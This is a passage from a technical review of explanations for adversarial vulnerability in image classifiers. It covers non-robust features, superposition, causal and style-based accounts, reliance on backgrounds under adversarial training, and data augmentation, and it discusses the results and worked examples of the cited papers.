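The comparison favours supervised learning on wrong-label datasets, largely regardless of the quality of the features. A supervised network can adjust every layer to amplify a faint pattern that predicts the labels. A self-supervised encoder trains without the labels, on images that look like ordinary photographs, and the probe that uses the labels can't change the encoder. The robust dataset doesn't pose this difficulty, because its images visibly resemble the class in their label.

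A constructed example shows how a pattern can be useful in the data but missing from an encoder. Let the label Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let N be independent noise with variance 4. The two measurements are:

$$X_1=Y+N,\qquad X_2=0.01\,Y$$

The sign of X₂ always gives the right label, but a shift of 0.02 reverses the sign. A supervised classifier that relies on X₂ is therefore always right without an attack and always wrong under one. Suppose a self-supervised network has to store one number for each data point and reconstruct both measurements from it. X₁ varies far more than X₂, so the network stores X₁ almost unchanged. A probe on that number predicts the right label 69% of the time, and the attack on X₂ hardly affects its accuracy.

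The wrong-label experiment also comes out differently for the supervised classifier and the probe. If an attacker shifts X₂ by 0.02 towards a random target, a supervised classifier can fit the targets using the sign of X₂, and the same rule is always right on unaltered data. The probe can learn almost nothing, because the targets are unrelated to X₁. Yet X₂ has a usefulness of 1 in the original data, whichever network trains on them. The example works equally well whether X₂ is content or style.

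A fairer experiment would fine-tune the self-supervised encoders on the labels too. If accuracy then rose to the supervised level, that would mean the original encoders did not represent the patterns.

### Features taken from self-supervised models

Li and colleagues extracted their non-robust features by attacking supervised models, which could also favour supervised learning. They addressed this in an appendix by attacking self-supervised models instead. In one version they started from random noise and adjusted it until the model treated the result like a particular photograph. This also removed the misleading visible content. They then trained with all four methods on these images and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10:

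| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image model | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Li and colleagues see this as further evidence that non-robust features are specific to a learning method. It also supports the objection to their main comparison, because the choice of model to attack largely determines which method does well. For example, supervised learning is among the methods that fail with features from a contrastive model. The robust features worked for every method even though they also came from a supervised model, but those images visibly show their class. The masked-image features are an exception to the pattern, since they helped contrastive learning almost as much as masked image modelling.

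Fragile features can vary in usefulness within supervised learning too. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell drones from other objects, using three frozen encoders. They altered images to make these classifiers predict random labels, then trained new classifiers on the altered images. With the strongest attack, the new classifiers for two of the three encoders recognised the attack patterns almost perfectly in other attacked images, but none did better than chance on the original test photographs. However, the attacks that produced the clearest results were 16 to 32 times as large as the 4/255 limit that Li and colleagues used, so these results are weak evidence about perturbations that people can't see.

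### Attacks between learning methods

If a learning method gains little from another method's non-robust features, attacks should rarely transfer between the two. Li and colleagues drew this conclusion from their usefulness scores, then tested it by attaching a linear classifier to each encoder and attacking the classification loss. Attacks transferred well among three supervised architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when a supervised and a contrastive network had the same architecture.

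The result fits the non-robust-feature account better than the paper's title suggests. Ilyas and colleagues had already found the same link between wrong-label learning and transfer when they compared architectures. But the result narrows their explanation of transfer, because networks trained on the same images can rely on different non-robust features if their training objectives differ.

In another test, Li and colleagues checked whether attacking the contrastive loss also harmed classification. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, a contrastive network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%, partly because the attack included random alterations to the image and extra layers that contrastive learning uses only in training. With both removed, accuracy fell to 59.8%. A simpler attack, which pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value, reduced accuracy to 33.2%.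 An ordinary attack on a supervised network reduced its accuracy to 0.8%.

### The robust dataset under a stronger attack

Li and colleagues also questioned whether training on robust features makes a network robust. They used a network hardened against ℓ∞ attacks to build a robust version of CIFAR-10, then trained new supervised networks on it in the ordinary way. At an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 4/255, these networks kept 17.0% accuracy under projected gradient descent but only 3.3% under AutoAttack. Self-supervised encoders trained on robust datasets also did poorly, although masked image modelling and diffusion gave slightly more robustness than contrastive and supervised learning. Among the four methods, the lowest accuracy was 0.23% when the robust features came from a supervised network and 1.16% when they came from a contrastive one.

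They suspect that the robustness Ilyas and colleagues reported came from too weak an attack, but another of their own tests makes this less likely. A supervised network trained on a robust dataset built from an ℓ2-robust network kept 8.2% accuracy under an ℓ2 AutoAttack, and 20.8% when training included flips, crops and colour changes. If the attack's limit was 0.5, as elsewhere in their paper, the second figure nearly matches the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with projected gradient descent. It is still far below what adversarial training achieves, so the broader point that robust features in the data don't guarantee a robust network holds.

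### What the two accounts implied

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness without reference to the training method. They say networks rely on non-robust features because training rewards predicting labels. Self-supervised training offers no such reward, so their account gives no strong reason to expect an encoder to learn these features. It doesn't rule this out either, since a pattern that predicts the label might also help to fill in a missing part of a picture. The low scores are compatible with the account but don't follow from it. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes the dependence on the learner explicit by defining a useful feature as one that a particular classifier has learned.

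Causal accounts don't clearly imply the low scores either. Zhang and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they learn a correlation between style and label. By this account, a self-supervised encoder should be hard to attack, because it trains without labels. The probe could learn the correlation later, but that wouldn't explain the attack that cut a contrastive network's accuracy to 33.2%, which used neither the labels nor the probe. That attack only had to move the encoder's output, so the encoder itself was unstable.

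A better argument uses the definition of style by von Kügelgen and colleagues. If the alterations used in contrastive learning destroy a fragile pattern, that pattern is style, and the encoder should learn to ignore it. This would explain low scores for contrastive learning, but not for masked image modelling or diffusion, which don't train an encoder to match altered copies. The argument also requires the alterations to destroy the pattern. Most ordinary attacks survived the alterations that Crawford and colleagues tried, though contrastive learning often uses heavier ones.

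Li and colleagues use the word "shortcut" for what they had measured, a feature that helps under one learning method and fails under others, so the word adds little to the results. When they call such effects "spurious", they mean that the same objective both trains and scores the features. They don't draw a causal graph or identify a style factor, and their successful prediction about transfer follows from the low scores alone.

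*Natural Jammers* (2026) accepts the shortcut reading but notes that the earlier experiments used only deliberately altered images. It identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features. These photographs could provide a separate test of the shortcut claim. If non-robust features matter only in supervised learning, they should mislead ordinary supervised networks on these photographs but not self-supervised ones.

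### Packing many features into few dimensions

The superposition account looks for the cause inside the network. It builds on toy models that Nelson Elhage and colleagues published in 2022, and Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis developed it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. It treats a layer's activity h as a sum of features:

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i f_i+b$$

Each f_i is a direction, a_i is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, which is called superposition, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature also slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary images if only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1,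 and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the target appears to rise by 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis tested how superposition relates to adversarial vulnerability in a model that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Making the features active less often increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it, though it dipped when the model arranged its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the mean overlap between features was about twice as large in ordinary models as in robust ones. One weakness is that changing how often the features are active also changes the data, but Gorton and Lewis think this would make them underestimate the effect.

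Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a real network, so they compared ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features in a large learned list. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial training may instead make the activity simpler without changing how tightly the network packs its features. In an ordinary network, a projected gradient descent attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

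Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a cleaner test. Each input to their network contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input with a matrix W_e and then scores each class c with a direction w_c. To move the answer from class s to class t, the best small perturbation is:

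$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

Projected gradient descent found attacks that closely matched this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Vulnerability disappears when the hidden layer gets wider, even though the data and the process that generates them stay the same. Neither data-based account predicts this, because the usefulness of a feature and the division between content and style don't depend on the layer's width.

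Stevinson and colleagues also explain why attacks transfer. When inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. This also helps explain the wrong-label experiments. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial images contain overlapping combinations of useful features, but a second network can benefit only if it can decode those combinations. Correlations in the data could provide the shared arrangement this requires, but the explanation would then again depend partly on the data.

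The evidence is weaker for ordinary image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack on a vision transformer would affect the classes other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Without an added bottleneck, stronger weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

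### Whether robust networks hold fewer features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate the share p_i of a layer's total activity that belongs to each feature, and calculated an effective number of features:

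$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Four equally active features give F = 4, and F approaches 1 if one of them dominates. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to 100% on two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features, while deep layers ended up with up to four times as many as before. These counts depend on the quality of the autoencoder, and Bereska and colleagues can't explain every pattern. Gorton and Lewis's ImageNet result could still hold, because ImageNet is a hard task for a ResNet-18. But a network can evidently become more robust while superposition increases, so the total amount of superposition doesn't determine vulnerability.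 The arrangement of features may matter more, as Gorton and Lewis, and also Stevinson and colleagues, suggest.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to combine the superposition account with the non-robust-feature account. On this view, adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. Elimadi used the same kind of toy model, with 30 features scaled up by a factor of 6 to make them robust and 70 scaled down to 0.2 to make them non-robust. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary model dropped none at two of those levels.

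The design makes this result likely. The attacker's limit is 10% of the average size of the input, which is about 1 at the highest sparsity level, whereas a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can therefore overwrite any weak feature, and the model can leave one out with little increase in reconstruction error. The task also has no labels, so these features are non-robust only in that they are weak. They aren't useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, which requires a correlation with a label.

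Researchers could also test the superposition account on the results of Li and colleagues. They could train supervised and contrastive networks of the same architecture on the same images, fit a linear classifier to each, and measure how the class directions overlap within each network. The account implies that attacks will transfer best between networks with the most similar overlaps, whichever learning method each network used.

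## Adversarial training and reliance on image backgrounds

Adversarial training changes which features a network relies on, so it offers a way to test the causal account. Zhang and colleagues, who designed CausalAdv, attribute adversarial vulnerability to spurious correlations between style and label. If they are right, an adversarially trained network should rely less on these correlations than an ordinary network does. Researchers can test this by changing image backgrounds, which most causal accounts treat as style, while leaving the object unchanged.

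*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports the opposite, that adversarially trained networks often relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did. In one experiment, a spurious correlation made networks harder to attack.

### Twenty robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues used ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Five networks of each architecture were trained against ℓ2 perturbations, with limits from 0.25 to 5, and five against ℓ∞ perturbations, with limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

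Two of Moayeri and colleagues' five benchmarks use pasted backgrounds. ImageNet-9 includes pictures in which the object is pasted onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions look equally artificial, so the gap in accuracy between them measures how much a network uses the link between background and class. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds against land or water. Bird and background match in 95% of the training pictures, and the gap is the drop in accuracy when they don't match. For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer, so that the rest of each network stayed robust.

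| Benchmark | ℓ2-trained networks with a larger gap than the ordinary network | ℓ∞-trained networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On images with random-class backgrounds, the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with the largest ℓ2 limit lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The ℓ∞ counts are about what coin tosses would produce, so these two benchmarks give clear evidence of greater reliance on backgrounds only for ℓ2 training.

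Two more benchmarks, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, mark which part of each image belongs to the object. Moayeri and colleagues added noise to the object or to its surroundings and compared the losses in accuracy. On both benchmarks, training against ℓ2 perturbations made networks less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations had this effect on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that with so many classes, a smaller change to a background is enough to make it suggest the wrong class.

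The last benchmark, ObjectNet, contains photos that people took of household objects in their own homes, in unusual places and positions. The robust networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary networks did. This wasn't true on ImageNet-C, which adds noise and blur to the whole picture and so preserves the link between object and background. The contrast suggests that robust networks lose extra accuracy when that link breaks. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, which may explain part of the loss.

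Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate in general, and networks that recognise objects poorly may rely more on backgrounds. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 limit scored 56.1% on ImageNet, while the ordinary one scored 75.8%. But lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because ℓ2 training had a stronger effect on the use of backgrounds than ℓ∞ training did, even between networks of similar accuracy. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ∞ limit scored 54.5%, and the other ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks can also be paired by accuracy.

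### Spreading weight to limit an attack

Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model that uses weights θ to predict a number Y from Gaussian features X with covariance Σ. Only the "core" features have non-zero weights in the true rule θ_opt. The "spurious" features correlate with the core ones but add no information about Y once the core ones are known.

An attacker may change X by any δ with an ℓp norm of at most ε. The worst change increases the size of the error by ε times another norm of the weights:

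$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

As with the linear features described earlier, this is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attacker and the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attacker. Moayeri and colleagues then average over the data. A Gaussian error with standard deviation σ has an average absolute size of √(2/π)·σ, so the adversarial loss is:

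$$L=c_2\sigma^2+\big(c_1\sigma+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \sigma^2=(\theta-\theta_{opt})^{\top}\Sigma(\theta-\theta_{opt})+\sigma_w^2$$

Here c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.363. σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise in Y.

Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.9. Let Y equal the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let ε be 0.5. These are the losses for a rule that uses only the core feature and for one that splits the weight equally:

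| Weights (core, spurious) | No attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ∞ attack, spurious feature scaled up threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.060 | 0.323 | 0.505 | 0.301 |

In the last column, the second weight falls to a third of 0.5, which keeps the predictions the same.

Splitting the weight between the two features makes ordinary predictions worse. But under an ℓ2 attack, it also reduces the norm of the weights from 1 to 0.71, which lowers the error caused by the attack by more than splitting raises the ordinary error. Splitting has no such advantage under an ℓ∞ attack, because the attacker can shift both features by 0.5 as easily as one. If the spurious feature is three times as large, a shift of 0.5 matters only a third as much, and relying on that feature becomes worthwhile again.

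The comparison slightly understates how well a rule can do with the core feature alone, because a rule can also limit an attack by shrinking its weights. The best rule that uses only the core feature gives it a weight of 0.93 and has a loss of 0.322, slightly lower than that of the equal split under ℓ2. But the best overall rule against the ℓ2 attacker still uses the spurious feature, with weights of about 0.69 and 0.25 and a loss of 0.264. Against the ℓ∞ attacker, the best rule ignores the spurious feature when both features are on the same scale.

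If the two features become independent in new data, the error of the rule with weights 0.69 and 0.25 rises from 0.029 to 0.169 without any attack. The error of the best core-only rule stays at 0.015.

Moayeri and colleagues mention that their model places core and spurious features in separate parts of the input. This suits backgrounds better than it suits colour, which the object and its surroundings share.

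### When ℓ∞ training reduces the reliance

In this linear model, ordinary training with enough data already gives the spurious feature no weight, so adversarial training can't reduce reliance on it. Yet some ℓ∞-trained networks seemed to rely on backgrounds less than ordinary networks. Moayeri and colleagues note that their theory doesn't explain this.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* offers a possible explanation. It studies classification with a spurious feature and a noisy core feature, so ordinary training uses both. Each feature forms two clusters, and its separability is the distance between them relative to their spread. The analysis fits a linear classifier to the original data, perturbs every example against it, fits a second classifier to the perturbed data, and tests both classifiers on data without the spurious correlation.

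In this setting, ℓ∞ perturbations can make the second classifier rely less on the spurious feature when the spurious correlation is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature is more separable. If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is more separable, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can increase this reliance.

A simple example shows why separability matters. Suppose the core clusters lie at a distance of 2 from the midpoint, the spurious clusters lie at a distance of 1, and all have the same spread. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.5 moves both features by 0.5 towards the wrong class. The core feature loses a quarter of its distance, while the spurious feature loses half wherever it agrees with the label. A classifier trained on the attacked examples will rely more on the core feature. If the distances are swapped, it will rely more on the spurious feature.

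Standard adversarial training gave the same pattern in the paper's experiments, but these used artificial data with only two features. Separability is hard to measure in photographs, so it is unclear whether this explains the mixed ℓ∞ results on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds.

These conditions concern the attacker's norm, the scale and separability of the features, and the strength of their correlation, and none of them involves what causes the label.

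### A colour cue that resists attack

Moayeri and colleagues also added a spurious correlation between colour and class to CIFAR-10. They raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, usually red for the first five classes and green for the other five. In the strongest version, 95% of the images had the colour that went with their class. They trained ResNet-18 networks with standard training and attacked them on test images with the same correlation.

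A stronger correlation raised networks' accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised their accuracy without an attack. Brightening some classes and darkening others had a similar effect, as did natural backgrounds. Robust networks fine-tuned and tested on same-class backgrounds did better under attack than those fine-tuned and tested on random backgrounds.

The non-robust-feature account explains this easily. Colour narrows ten classes to five, and an attacker with the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can undo only about an eighth of a shift of 0.25. Colour is therefore a useful robust feature, which a network can still use when an attack destroys the finer details.

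An earlier constructed example also linked style to the label through a confounder, but its style signal was so small that a tiny shift could reverse it, so relying on style made the classifier vulnerable. In both cases style predicts the label without causing it, and relying on it protects the classifier only when the signal is large.

Researchers could check this within the CIFAR-10 experiment by reducing the colour shift from 0.25 to 0.01 and using a weak attack that can still reverse it. The non-robust-feature account predicts that a stronger correlation would then stop helping and probably start to hurt. If spurious correlations in themselves caused vulnerability, they should do harm at both sizes, but the published result already contradicts this for the 0.25 shift.

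### Whether fragile style is a separate matter

Moayeri and colleagues concede that the backgrounds they studied may differ from the spurious features blamed for vulnerability in earlier papers. Their finding about backgrounds is also logically compatible with the claim about the origin of adversarial examples. If every successful attack exploits a spurious correlation, then a network that relies on none is safe, but a safe network could still rely on correlations that the attacker can't reach. The finding contradicts a different claim, that relying on any spurious correlation makes a network vulnerable.

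Moayeri and colleagues say their results challenge the views of Ilyas and colleagues, among others. This seems mistaken, because backgrounds are mostly robust features. Adversarial training steers a network away from fragile features, so the network has to rely more on robust ones, which include backgrounds. The non-robust-feature account is consistent with the result but doesn't strictly imply it, because the network could have relied more on robust features of the object instead.

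The collider graph doesn't explain the ImageNet-9 result. If style is independent of the label, backgrounds from the same class and from random classes should work equally well. Robust networks did much better with backgrounds from the same class, so they must have used a link between background and label. The graph could still explain greater sensitivity to noise in the background, since adversarial training also made predictions more sensitive to style in the lighting example.

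Defenders of the causal account can narrow it to the claim that attacks exploit style factors that a small perturbation can change. This version adds only one claim to the non-robust-feature account, that the fragile features don't belong to the object, and the results of Springer and colleagues already cast doubt on that claim.

Attacking networks on their training distribution can't test this claim. Suppose a faint pattern causes the label in one dataset, while a confounder causes both the pattern and the label in another. The two datasets can have the same distribution and so produce the same vulnerable network. Only an intervention on the pattern would distinguish the datasets, because it would change the correct label in the first but not the second.

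The narrower claim is still testable if its proponents name a fragile style factor in advance. For example, they might suspect that networks identify some classes by faint noise from the cameras that photographed them. They could test this by photographing the same kinds of object with other cameras. On the new photographs, ordinary networks should lose much of their lead in accuracy over adversarially trained ones if the fragile features are mostly camera noise, but keep it if those features belong to the objects. The non-robust-feature account doesn't imply either result, so this would test only the causal account.

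### The worst case that causal predictors are best for

Another part of causal theory gives good reason to expect what Moayeri and colleagues found. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, considers predictions across many environments, such as countries or periods of time. The aim is to choose weights b that keep the error as low as possible in the worst environment:

$$\arg\min_b\,\max_{e\in\mathcal F}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e-X^eb)^2\big]=\text{causal parameter}$$

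The equation holds when ℱ contains every environment that neither acts on Y directly nor changes how Y depends on its causes. These environments may change X by any amount. A rule based on Y's causes has the same error in all of them, but a large enough change to X can push the error of any other rule above any bound.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, show what happens when the changes are limited. One of their examples has two equations:

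$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$$

A is +1 or −1 and might stand for two batches of an experiment. H is a hidden confounder, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. Ordinary least squares gives a coefficient of 1.67, because a high X also suggests a high H. Now suppose that new data replace A with a fixed shift t. The expected squared error of a coefficient b is:

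$$(1-b)^2t^2+(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1$$

| Coefficient | t = 1 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (1) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Ordinary least squares (1.67) | 3.67 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (1.29) | 4.10 | 4.28 | 6.06 |

The causal coefficient does worse than ordinary least squares until the shift exceeds 2, twice the size of the shifts in the training data. Anchor regression adds a penalty that depends on the strength of the shifts one wants to guard against. The version in the table has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to about 2.24. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also looked at shifts in the hidden confounder, where the causal coefficient did worse than ordinary least squares at every strength.

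Adversarial perturbations are small, so the guarantee for unlimited shifts doesn't apply to them. They also work differently. In the example, a shift in X carries over to Y, whereas someone who edits an image file leaves the label as it was. This is closer to measurement error. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that guarding against independent random errors with a variance of up to γ in each feature leads to ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

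$$\min_b\;\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-X^{\top}b)^2\big]+\gamma\sum_k b_k^2$$

This penalty favours small weights spread over correlated features, whether or not those features cause Y. In the earlier example with one core and one spurious feature, random errors with variance 0.25 would make the best weights about 0.58 and 0.30. Moayeri and colleagues' formula penalises the size of the weights for a similar reason, but its errors are chosen by an attacker instead of being random.

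Allowing unlimited interventions on the image wouldn't produce a better classifier either. If the label causes the image, as when someone writes digits from a list, no pixel causes the label. The classifier with the best worst-case performance would then ignore the image, because an attacker who can replace the whole image can defeat any classifier that uses it.

Causal theory correctly implies that training against small perturbations needn't produce a causal predictor. The non-causal formula of Moayeri and colleagues implies the same, so this result doesn't favour the causal account. But the causal account also predicts which new data will harm a robust network. Corruptions that leave the link between object and background intact should cause little extra loss of accuracy, and photographs that break the link should cause more, as results on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet suggest. The definition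 of a robust feature refers only to perturbations of the original data, so it doesn't indicate which correlations will disappear in photographs taken elsewhere.

### Causal predictors under natural shifts

Natural changes of setting are often too mild for causal predictors to have an advantage. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared predictors on 16 tasks with tabular data about subjects such as health, employment and education. Each task had separate domains for training and testing, such as different racial groups for predicting diabetes. They used published research and medical advice to decide which features caused the target. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects.

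In all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, predictors that used every feature were more accurate than those that used only causes, in both old and new domains. The causal predictors lost at least as much accuracy when the domain changed. Adding the target's effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, but they conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. In their simulations, causal predictors were more accurate only after a strong shift.

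Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the features labelled as causes may have been the wrong ones. In three tasks with especially large gaps between the predictors, many of these features were among those whose relationship with the target changed most between domains, while the relationship hardly changed for many of the other features. A true causal mechanism should be stable, so they suspect that some features were mislabelled as causes or that there were hidden confounders.

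This diagnosis is reasonable, but it can become circular. If an unstable relationship is enough to show that a feature wasn't properly causal, no result could count against the claim that causal relationships are stable. Classifying features as causal or non-causal would need other evidence, such as experiments.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the causal predictor performed best once the influence of the non-causal features reversed. But their formula calculates the target from those features, so the reversal changes the mechanism that produces the target, and Bühlmann's theorem does not cover that kind of change.

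Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why predictors based on stable relationships often perform worse than ordinarily trained ones. Researchers usually can't identify the stable features from the training domains, and those features may predict weakly on their own. For example, if skin cancer develops the same way in two groups of patients, its causes are safe predictors, but adding a symptom that also appears the same way in both groups would improve the prediction.

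A few labelled examples from the new domain can help decide whether to include the symptom. Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear regression, that this works reliably only if the candidate rules' errors in the new domain differ by at least the order of log(k)/n, where k is the number of candidates and n is the number of labelled examples. Large shifts tend to create large differences in error, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new domain is very different from the old one.

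### Backgrounds that help some classes and hurt others

Ordinary test photographs usually come from the same sources as the training photographs, so their backgrounds predict the class about as well as they did in training. Luo and colleagues tested how much classifiers depend on backgrounds by using a segmentation model to remove them from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell substantially for many classes, but hardly changed or rose for others.

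They call the background "supportive" in the first case and "spurious" in the second. But a background doesn't cause the label in either case, so these terms separate useful features from harmful ones, not causes from non-causes. Some of the drop may also occur because an object looks unnatural without surroundings. ImageNet-9 avoids this problem by comparing two kinds of pasted background.

Luo and colleagues used the distinction to improve adversarial training. Their previous method subtracted the estimated influence of the background from the network's training target for every image. The new method estimates how much to subtract for each image. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.56% on CIFAR-10 and 42.85% on ImageNet, 1.46 and 1.15 points higher than the previous method's. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs also rose by 1.22 points. On CIFAR-10, using the same setting for all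 images of a class gave 53.73%, and one fixed setting for all images gave 52.99%.

If all reliance on style made networks vulnerable, removing the influence of every background should have worked best. The gains suggest that it removes too much. They don't establish that the method can tell helpful backgrounds from harmful ones, because its score measures something else:

$$b(x)=\frac{s^+-s^-}{s^++s^-+\xi},\qquad s^+=\big[p(y|x)-p(y|x')\big]_+,\quad s^-=\big[p(y|x')-p(y|x)\big]_+$$

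Here p(y|x) is a separate classifier's confidence in the correct class for the full image, and p(y|x′) is its confidence in that class after noise has replaced the object. The subscript + sets negative values to zero, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Only one of s⁺ and s⁻ can be above zero, so the score is almost always close to +1 or −1. A second network then learns to predict the score, and its predictions can fall between these values.

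The score measures whether the object adds to the classifier's confidence, although Luo and colleagues read a positive score as a sign that the background is helpful or neutral. Suppose a classifier is 60% confident that a picture of a cow on a beach shows a cow, and 1% confident once noise covers the animal. The score is close to +1, although the beach probably made the cow harder to recognise. For a cow in a pasture, the classifier's confidence might be 60% with the animal visible and 70% with it covered. That score is close to −1, although the pasture is evidence for the right answer. Comparing the full picture with the object alone would show whether the background adds to the classifier's confidence. Luo and colleagues made this comparison when they removed the backgrounds from ImageNet pictures.

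## Data augmentation as an intervention on style

Luo and colleagues removed backgrounds to see how much classifiers depend on them, whereas data augmentation changes style during training. Engineers randomly crop, rotate, recolour or repaint the training images and keep the labels, so the network trains on many versions of the same object. On the causal reading, each altered copy shows how the image would have looked if someone had intervened on its style and left its content alone.

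If networks are vulnerable because they rely on style, as this reading holds, augmentation that varies style should make them harder to attack. On the non-robust-feature account, augmentation should help only where it disturbs the image in directions that the attacker may use, whether or not those directions are style. Random alterations should also help much less than adversarial training. A random change of ℓ2 size 0.5 to a small colour image with 3,072 values typically moves the image by only about 0.009 along any given direction, whereas an attacker can move it the full 0.5 along the most damaging one.

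### When an altered image can replace an altered scene

Ilse and colleagues work out when augmentation can stand in for a real intervention. Altering the finished image has to give the same result as changing the setting before taking the picture:

$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f(s,c)\big)=f\big(\mathrm{do}(s),\,c\big)$$

Here f is the process that produces the image, s is the features that depend on the setting, and c is the features that the label produces. Rotating a scan of a handwritten digit meets this condition, because rotating the page before scanning it would have given the same picture. Recolouring a photograph of a cow doesn't quite meet it, because that changes the cow's coat as well as the grass.

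They also propose a way to choose augmentations in advance, which requires training images from several settings, or domains. For each candidate augmentation, they train a classifier to recognise an image's domain, then select the augmentation that makes the domain hardest to recognise. They tested the method on digits at an unfamiliar angle, on digits whose link between colour and label had reversed, and on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with one of the four kinds left out of training.

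| Test | Ordinary training | Selected augmentations | All candidates together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured digits | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

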